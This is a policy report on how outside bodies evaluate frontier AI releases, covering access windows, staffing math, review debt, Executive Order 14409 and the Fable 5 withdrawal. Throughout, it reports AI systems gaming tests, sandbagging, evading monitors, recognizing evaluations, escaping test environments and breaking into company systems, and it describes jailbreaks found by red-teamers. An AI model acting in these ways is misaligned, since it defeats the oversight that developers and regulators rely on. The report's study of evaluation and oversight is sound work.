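# Reviewing Frontier AI Releases in Weeks: How Oversight Bodies Can Keep Pace Without Becoming Rubber Stamps

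## What oversight bodies decide, and three ways to decide in time

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and release new ones every few weeks or months. Developers often let outsiders test a model before its release, mostly by choice. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. An oversight body is any group outside the developer's management that examines a release and can advise on it, delay it or stop it. Some are small nonprofits working under an agreement with the developer, others are government agencies, and nearly all are short of time.

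In February 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before its release. The version was an earlier checkpoint, a snapshot saved during development, so it differed slightly from the model the public would get. Evaluators in that position have to choose their tests, run an unfamiliar model on them, and read enough of its output to tell a real limit of the model from a fault in the set-up. Then they have to write up their findings in a form that the person deciding about the release can use.

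METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is an example of a useful assessment. METR picked 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but couldn't establish one because the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tried could solve. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion falls well short of "safe to release", but it addresses a particular danger, and METR stated its degree of confidence and disclosed that its tests were no longer hard enough to measure the model's limits.

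### What there is to review

A release happens when a developer makes a model available to people outside the company, through an app, through a programming interface or by publishing the model itself for download. Each release is a package of the model, the safeguards around it and the terms on which people may use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two packages. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. It therefore makes sense to judge whether a release is safe only for a specific package and a specific group of users.

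A reviewer can examine the model's capabilities. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses. The institute ran the test with cyber safeguards switched off. Such results indicate what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, rather than how the product behaves for ordinary users.

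Safeguards need their own tests. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), specialists in biological risk asked the model for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate blocking filters disabled, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a second line of defense. It was still worth finding because users with trusted access may work without the filters and attackers may get around them.

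Finally, outsiders can review the developer's own risk assessment. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Outsiders can ask whether the evidence supports that judgment and whether Anthropic drew the line in the right place. In practice, they often do less. For example, METR (2026) noted that its review of Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

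### What a body can do with the result

Reviews usually end in advice. OpenAI acted on SecureBio's advice, but developers are not required to act on any they receive. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that testing achieves little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to listen to them.

Publication adds pressure from customers, journalists and legislators if the reviewer controls the text. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were better in one respect.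 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR had secured the right to say so.

Delay means holding a release until someone has answered a stated question. Without an end date, it has the same effect as a block. Delay is suitable when evidence is incomplete, because the reviewer only has to show that an important question is open, whereas a block requires some case that the model is dangerous.

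Blocking does happen. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within days the US government restricted it over a cybersecurity-related jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards). According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic restored access worldwide on July 1. The government acted after people already had the model, which is a weaker position than stopping a release beforehand.

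### Speed, independence and authority

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, treats information, authority, independence and time as separate conditions of control. An oversight body can lack any one of them while having the rest, so ranking bodies from weak to strong wrongly treats strength as a single quantity.

METR is fast but has no authority to stop a release. It is also only partly independent. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, by contrast, held broad powers over Credit Suisse. It used many of them and voiced concern for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend. The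 regulator overseeing the Boeing 737 MAX had all the authority it needed but gave up its independence by letting Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

Independence also has several parts. NASA requires the team that checks its safety-critical software to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the builders. An AI evaluator also needs access that the developer cannot withdraw at will. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left the AI Security Institute out of its pre-release testing. Although the institute does not depend on Anthropic for money, it needs the company to provide the model.

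So fixing one shortage does not fix the others. Extending testing from one week to four would not give an evaluator the power to stop a release, and a legal veto is of little use to a body that learns about the release from the press.

### The test for a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is a review whose result would be the same whatever the evidence showed. A long run of approvals does not prove that a body is a rubber stamp, since every release may have deserved approval. A body that would object to every release, whatever the evidence, is also a rubber stamp. The result of a review can be a change to safeguards as well as a decision on release. SecureBio's review was not a rubber stamp on safeguards, because a bad finding led to a changed model. Whether an equally bad finding would have changed the release date is a separate question.

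Some reviews pass this test and still fail to protect anyone, because the evidence would look the same whether or not the model was dangerous. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognized the tests (Fortune, 2025). METR raised a related worry about GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehavior was fairly overt. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because they might have learned to evade detection. An oversight body in this position can weigh its evidence honestly and still reach the wrong answer. It needs deeper access and better tests, and new powers would not help it much.

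Outsiders can seldom rerun a review with different evidence to see what happens, so they have to detect rubber stamping by indirect signs.

### Three designs

A standing committee has its members, rules and calendar in place before any case arrives. An apartment building's board, for example, meets on the first Monday of the month to consider requests such as knocking down a wall. It doesn't have to recruit members or argue about conflicts of interest after a request comes in. Those preliminaries could take up the whole week if a model arrives for review a week before launch.

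With pre-authorization, an oversight body sets the conditions for later releases in advance, then only has to check each release against them. A credit card works the same way. The bank examines the customer once and sets a limit, then checks each purchase against it in seconds.

Rapid response means acting on incomplete evidence within days and doing a fuller review afterwards. For example, if two customers report glass in a brand of baby food, a supermarket takes that brand off its shelves the same afternoon, and the investigation into what went wrong at the factory follows.

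These designs are not rivals. A standing committee can write the conditions for pre-authorization, and the same people can be on call for emergencies.

Case-by-case approval is a separate permission for each product, given after its own full review. People often confuse it with pre-authorization because both come before the product goes out and the terms are used loosely. When American health insurers demand "prior authorization", for example, they usually mean that they will judge each request on its own, which is case-by-case approval. Banks approve car loans the same way. They check the borrower's income and debts for each new loan, and lending for one car does not commit them to lending for the next.

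Under case-by-case approval, reviewers reconsider the whole question for every release, so their workload grows with the number of releases. Under pre-authorization, they debate the conditions once, and a release that fails a condition or falls outside them goes to full review. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that such rules only move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. SecureBio's finding shows how much depends on the measuring. A condition satisfied by the good record of earlier OpenAI models would have let the weak variant through, while one requiring a fresh test would have caught it.

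Where the argument takes place also determines who can join it. External stakeholders are people outside the developer with a stake in the release, including independent evaluators, affected sectors such as hospitals and banks, civil society, the public and, where named, governments. Only a few of them can do anything with a confidential model in a week, but many more could comment on a draft set of conditions. Microsoft AI allowed six weeks for public comment on the draft code of conduct for its models that it published in September 2026. That is a reasonable period for a code, but it is longer than the entire review of many releases.

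### Three fields that had to decide quickly

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm once patients are using them. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and regulators search the reports for a safety signal, meaning information that suggests a new or changed risk and deserves investigation. Trials before approval cannot replace this monitoring because they are too small to reliably detect rare harms. If a drug gravely harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a one in four chance of including at least one case. The regulator therefore learns of rare harms while people are still taking the drug. Waiting may injure more of them, but withdrawing the drug hastily takes a useful medicine from patients who need it.

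In a bank stress test, supervisors describe a hypothetical recession, with a set fall in house prices and rise in unemployment, and estimate how much each bank would lose and whether it would have enough capital left. The method became prominent in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when lenders could not tell sound banks from failing ones and were pulling back from both. Supervisors had to assess many banks at once, by an announced date, before lenders' doubts brought down solvent banks.

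Emergency standard setting means issuing technical or safety rules without the usual months or years of drafting and consultation. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, companies that had never made ventilators or medical masks needed specifications, and hospitals needed some assurance about what they were buying. American workplace law allows the regulator to issue a temporary standard immediately if workers face grave danger. Emergency rules often include a sunset clause, under which they lapse on a set date unless someone renews them.

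### Where the comparison is weak

Drug regulators normally receive trial data that the company has gathered under a plan fixed beforehand, and bank supervisors receive audited accounts. Reviewers of frontier models receive neither. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic may have reported all of this faithfully, but no one in an auditor's role had checked it first. Audits can fail, as Enron's did, but they give bank supervisors figures that a third party has signed.

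Models can also react to being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected. In this respect, AI evaluations are more like bank stress tests than drug trials, because banks know when a test is coming and prepare for it.

Unlike an unapproved drug in a laboratory freezer, an AI model can do harm before it is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review tied to the release date would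 have come too late to prevent these break-ins.

Rosenbacke and colleagues say that their proposals take principles, not thresholds, from banking and financial markets. The same restraint is sensible here. An AI oversight body can learn a good deal from the older fields about who should sit on it, what should trigger a hold and when a temporary measure should end. It can learn much less about how much evidence is enough, because reviewers in those fields start with evidence that others have spent months or years collecting. A reviewer of a frontier model has to collect much of the evidence and judge it within the same few days.

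## How much time a review has and how much it needs

A reviewer's time with a model starts when the developer gives access and ends at the release, or when the same people have to move to the next model. The interval between releases, called the release cadence, ranged from four days to eight weeks in 2026, depending on which releases one counts.

### Three counts of the same industry

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes models' release dates and their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its data include 58 models released between January 1 and August 13, 2026, or about one every four days. Many were far from the frontier. Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 142 in April, when the record was above 158. Others belonged to the same family, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, which OpenAI released on the same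 day.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each been releasing a new flagship, meaning the developer's main numbered model, about every two months. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in seven steps averaging 56 days each. Anthropic's Opus models came about 60 days apart between November 2025 and July 2026, or 48 days apart counting Claude Fable 5. xAI's Grok models came an average of 59 days apart from February to August 2026.

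The smallest count includes only releases that raised the capability frontier by scoring higher on the index than every earlier model. There were 13 from September 12, 2024 to June 9, 2026, an average of 53 days apart. The shortest gap was 16 days and the longest was 104. Such releases used to be much rarer. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 352 days passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it.

Only four of the 58 models released in 2026 set a record, which explains most of the difference between the counts. Two of the counts are also easy to confuse, because industry-wide records and a single developer's flagships both arrive every seven or eight weeks. A body that reviews five developers, each releasing flagships at that rate, gets a new one every ten or eleven days on average.

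Records are a poor basis for planning an oversight body's workload. Nobody can be sure a model has set a record until it has benchmark scores, which outsiders usually get only after release. The margins can also be tiny, as when GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, far less than the uncertainty in its score. And a model can need a thorough review without setting a record. GPT-5.6 Sol fell 1.4 points short of the record, yet METR caught it cheating on tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

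Flagships are a better basis, provided the body doesn't rely on product names alone. Google's "Pro" models are nominally its strongest, but Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157 in August, against 155 for the latest Pro model in the data. A sensible rule would cover each developer's flagship and any other model the developer expects to outscore its previous best. Developers have internal scores before release, so they can tell the body in time which models those are. Smaller updates can get a lighter review.

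Even a good count of releases measures reviewers' workload and is a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had to adjust for release frequency because more frequent releases can look like faster improvement. If a developer splits one large upgrade into three small ones, the models end up equally capable, but the oversight body has three reviews to do instead of one.

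### How long reviewers have had

The best-known figure for how long an outside evaluation should take comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. It describes "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point calls this a requirement, but "appropriate" is weaker and leaves room for exceptions. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same number and says substantially novel systems often need that long.

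Actual access windows have mostly been shorter. The best collection is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did much of the compiling and miclchen spot-checked the result, so anyone relying on a single entry should check the original document. The table below adds the evaluators' own accounts where they exist, and the case of Claude Mythos 5.1 from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

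| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
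| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | miclchen |
| | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | Length not stated | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | No access before release | Ticong |

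GPT-5's review period came closest to the European figure. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on July 10, 2025, 20 business days before the release, and shared preliminary results on August 1. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days to review Anthropic's Opus 4.5, then three working days for Opus 4.6, and then none for Mythos 5.1. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6.

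That sequence doesn't show that access is shrinking everywhere, because many outside evaluations have no published duration and could have been longer or shorter. Kelly quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. SecureBio and the security company Irregular also tested it, but knowing who tested a model isn't enough to determine how long they had.

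Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run existing tests and try basic attacks, but they usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. This is a judgment based on evaluators' reports, since nobody has given matched teams different amounts of time with the same model. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of longer reviews. A developer may keep changing the model during a 20-day review, so the reviewers could end up assessing a version that is never released.

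### Where the days go

METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, but its log shows that the main results came from the last week. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025. The next day it received a version with readable reasoning and sent OpenAI questions about the model and its training. A newer checkpoint followed on November 7. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on November 10 and confirmed on November 11 that the newer checkpoint was final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14 and published on November 19. Apart from some work on the early checkpoint, every result in the report dates from after the bug warning.

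Set-up is the easiest stage to do earlier. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Current tests often give the model tools and a computer, and evaluators have to build and secure that environment. Anthropic reported that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in one partner's test environment to read files outside it.

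An early checkpoint lets evaluators sort out such problems before the final model arrives. It can also expose faults in the tests themselves. By reading failed attempts from an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Removing them raised its main estimate of the model's ability from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. (METR measures ability by the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.)

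Findings about the model itself carry over less safely to the released version, because a later checkpoint can behave differently. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model got both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Providing both is the right approach, as long as assessors have enough days to test the final candidates.

Preparing tests in advance saves the most time in the testing stage. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks for which it already had human completion times, mostly from contractors who had done the tasks. No team could design those tasks and time people on them within two weeks.

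But prepared tests become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company retired two cybersecurity evaluations that had become too easy, and that the model got a perfect score on a third, possibly inflated because it remembered old vulnerabilities. OpenAI also retired a biology test, partly because some checkpoints had worked out how many answers were correct from a variable name containing "single_true". An oversight body therefore needs people to build new tests between reviews, and it has to include their time when it calculates its capacity.

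Someone then has to read what the model did. METR used an AI monitor to search 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human readers confirmed cheating in 14. This greatly reduced the reading, but the monitor probably misses some cheating, since it had caught 95% of it in a set of known cases. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a similar AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

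AI assistance helps less with the judgment that follows. How METR scored cheating hardly mattered for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose estimate moved only from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. It mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate was about 11 hours if METR scored cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it scored cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, if it threw those attempts out. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The problem was the tasks themselves, so another week of testing with them would probably not have settled the matter.

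Reviewers can start questioning the developer before anyone tests the model. METR waited five days for the most critical answers on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to an existing questionnaire and supplied a set-up guide for assessors, an approach that should be faster. METR did not independently verify the 2025 answers, and checking such answers would use up some of the time saved.

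Reviewers can sometimes examine the developer's work instead of repeating it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outsiders reviewed the company's worst-case tests of its open model gpt-oss. Those tests needed more computing infrastructure than most evaluators have. The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. The process still took several weeks, so it helped more by making outside review feasible than by saving time.

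The last stages are the hardest to shorten because they depend on the developer. If reviewers find a flaw, the developer has to fix it and the reviewers have to test the fix. The AI Security Institute found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work, but it couldn't properly test the final configuration, as Transformer reported. OpenAI also needs time to review an evaluator's report before publication. A schedule that uses every available day for testing leaves no room for either step. A body with 20 business days would do well to reserve the last five for the final version and agree on that with the developer before the review begins.

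### How many teams a body needs

Suppose five developers each release a flagship model every 49 days, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and each review occupies one team for 28 days. An average of about 2.9 reviews (5 × 28 / 49) would then be in progress at once, so three teams seem like enough.

Three teams would be enough if models arrived at even intervals and every review took the same time. With a new model every 9.8 days and the teams taking turns, each team would get one every 29.4 days and finish its previous review with more than a day to spare. But releases arrive unevenly and reviews vary in length. When three models arrive in one week, a queue forms, and teams that are busy 95% of the time have almost no spare time to clear it.

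The Erlang C formula, which telephone engineers used to work out how long callers would wait for an operator, gives the size of that queue. Let *a* be the average number of reviews in progress (2.86 before rounding) and *c* the number of teams. The probability *P* that a new model finds every team busy is

P = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + T), where T = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the mean wait is P × 28 / (c − a) days. With three teams, T is 81.6 and the other terms add up to 7.9, so P is 0.91. The gap between *c* and *a* is only 0.14. Dividing by such a small number produces a mean wait of about 180 days.

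The table shows this wait for three, four and five teams, and how it changes if releases slow to one every 56 days, OpenAI's recent average, or if reviews take three weeks.

| Teams | Release every 49 days, 28-day review | Release every 56 days, 28-day review | Release every 49 days, 21-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 days | 39 days | 13 days |
| 4 | 11 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 5 | 3 days | 1 day | Under 1 day |

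Adding a fourth team cuts the wait from 180 days to 11. Shortening each review by a week instead cuts it to 13 without hiring anyone. Working on early checkpoints and preparing tests in advance can therefore shorten the wait about as much as adding a team, if it frees the reviewers a week sooner. Conversely, a three-team body that copes comfortably with 21-day reviews will fall far behind if it lengthens them to 28 days without adding staff.

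The formula assumes that models arrive independently and at random, that review lengths vary widely around their average, and that the body reviews models in order of arrival. If every review took exactly 28 days, the wait with three teams would fall by roughly half. The formula also assumes that any team can review any model. Biologists can't stand in for cybersecurity specialists, so a body with separate specialist teams would have longer waits than the table shows. The figures are also long-run averages, and a new body with three teams and no backlog would take many years to approach a 180-day wait. The pace of releases would surely have changed by then, so the 180-day figure is best read as a sign that three teams are too few.

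Real releases also come in bunches. Between July 8 and July 24, 2026, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic each released a main model, and three of them released another by August 13. If those eight models had arrived for 28-day reviews in the same pattern, starting with every team free, three teams would not have been enough. The review of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash would have started 15 days late, and by mid-August each new model would have waited three weeks. With four teams, the longest wait would have been 12 days, for Claude Opus 5, and five teams would have kept up.

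The least realistic assumption is that no developer leaves the queue. A developer that doesn't need a body's permission won't hold a release for months because the reviewers are busy. It will go ahead with a shallow review or none. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports in 2025 but only two between January and late September 2026. METR also spent part of 2026 on broader risk assessments and on shorter reviews of Anthropic's models, so the drop partly reflects how it chose to use its limited staff. If a release needs approval, the shortage of review teams delays it, and the body can expect pressure to shorten its reviews.

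For five developers at this cadence, four full teams is about the minimum for four-week reviews, and five is safer. With five, each team would spend 57% of its time reviewing releases, leaving time for the necessary work of building next season's tests.

### Two clocks and review debt

An outsider can't easily tell whether checking is keeping up with building. In their October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of frontier system. Time to build is the time from the start of training until the system is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review with contents fixed in advance. The review has to establish what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose "check" over "understand"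 because a review can have a defined end and understanding may not.

Both numbers are easy to manipulate. A developer could start counting building time late, or define the review so narrowly that it finishes early. The proposal would therefore have an independent supervisor measure both times, keep the raw logs, record building time in stages and publish any change in the counting rules. Until such a supervisor exists, a developer could measure both times itself and disclose that it did.

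Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that neither number establishes safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. There is also no reason why checking must take less time than building, or why a system should become dangerous when the two times are equal. They treat the comparison as a warning sign.

Today's access windows can't serve as the second clock, because a seven-day window closes after seven days whether or not the reviewers have finished, and the proposal rules out deadlines set by the developer. Even a properly measured time to check would leave out the time a model spends waiting for reviewers. If a model took 200 days to build and 28 to check, both clocks would look fine, but with three review teams covering five developers, the model may have waited weeks before the second clock started. Developers also build several models at once, so the time to build one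 is a poor guide to how soon the next will arrive. A body that adopts the clocks should also publish its waiting time and the interval between releases alongside them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on review debt, the unresolved findings from one model that developers carry into the training or release of the next. They want each developer to publish, in advance, a rule for what must be complete before the next major step. The rule might list certain evaluations, reviews of serious incidents, and open questions that someone must either resolve or explicitly accept. The clocks would then show pressure building, and the rule would determine when to pause. A developer could publish such a rule on its own, but being the only company bound by one would put it at a disadvantage, so they leave it to a later contract to make the rule binding.

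Debt can build up even when access isn't the problem. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorized activity by its AI agents in May 2026, but the company understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case to argue that the delay between a warning sign and an adequate assessment is worth recording, though they don't derive a general ratio from those two months.

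A debt register might include an entry for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026, it reported that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI said it was still investigating. Nineteen days later, it added two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same system card. A completion rule would have required OpenAI to say, before adding them, whether it had to finish the investigation first or could go ahead without finishing it, and who had accepted the risk.

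## How outside reviews of frontier models went in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, developers generally chose who reviewed their models, which version the reviewers saw and how long they had it. One of the larger reviews was the Microsoft AI Red Team's work on GPT-5, in which more than 70 experts attacked several checkpoints over several weeks. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out, so the review was not independent.

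Government institutes were more independent but had only about a week or less with each model. Anthropic admitted that it had given AISI "fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI, the American institute, had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards). Both institutes could report problems to Anthropic, but neither could hold the release. The reviewers that miclchen names for 2025 and 2026 are all specialist testing groups, government institutes or Microsoft, with no hospitals, banks or civil society groups among them.

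### A reviewer that declined to conclude

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5, so Apollo had at most 12 days to test it, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that. Apollo decided it needed more experiments and expected them to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give any formal assessment.

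Anthropic released the model anyway, so Apollo's refusal had no direct effect on anyone's safety. But Anthropic went without a favorable verdict from Apollo and disclosed the refusal in the model's system card, where a careful customer could learn that a specialist in deceptive behavior had not reached a view. That is better than a statement like "we found no evidence of deception", which many readers would take as good news even if the testers had barely started.

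The drawback is that readers also don't learn what Apollo did see. METR handled a similar problem differently with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It rejected its own measurement as unreliable, explained why, and still gave a limited conclusion based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers could judge how much to trust that conclusion.

A reviewer's refusal would achieve more if the developer had agreed beforehand on what would follow. Anthropic, for example, could have promised to give reviewers ten more working days before release if they lacked time for a necessary experiment. Without such a promise, the developer can launch anyway and invite someone less demanding next time. Apollo has still received some work, since OpenAI had it assess GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later.

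### Executive Order 14409

The US government took a larger role in the spring of 2026. On May 5, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to hand over new models before release, according to the news digest SEN-X (2026). Anthropic had already been doing such work with government partners for nearly two years.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process for reviewing models. The agencies first develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense, and set a threshold on it. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber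 Director and the president's science adviser. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The order sets no date or test for the public release that follows.

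The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on September 20, the government's window could open on August 2, seven weeks before the public launch. The order doesn't make clear when the window should start if there are no trusted partners.

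BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the order with a draft that Trump had rejected in May, hours before a planned signing. The draft allowed up to 90 days for review, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Ninety days is longer than the roughly 56 days between one OpenAI flagship and the next, so OpenAI could have had two models under review at once. Fourteen days contain ten business days, half the minimum of 20 that the European code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The signed order allows at most 30 days, or about 21 business days, so even its longest reviews would barely exceed the European minimum.

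The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licensing scheme, but this wording does not change the government's other powers, including its control over exports.

No one outside government and the AI companies has a role in judging the model. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only as organizations that should get access to better defensive tools.

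### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used its export powers ten days later. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help.

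But AISI was making progress toward one. Xander Davies of the institute wrote on launch day that its team had developed a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that after two more days, the team had extended it to some multi-step tasks in which the model uses software tools.

The finding that led to the directive came from Amazon, which also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received the directive, which ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

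Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. It tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier (an automated filter) that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

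Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI meant the old safeguards too, the shutdown caused major disruption for little extra safety. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, but the government's letter contained no reasoning to weigh against it.

New evidence changed the outcome of this review within days, so it was not a rubber stamp. Its main fault was that nobody had agreed beforehand on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would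 score very low on the first criterion. An oversight body could use such a scale, but it shouldn't let the developers alone decide which score triggers a recall.

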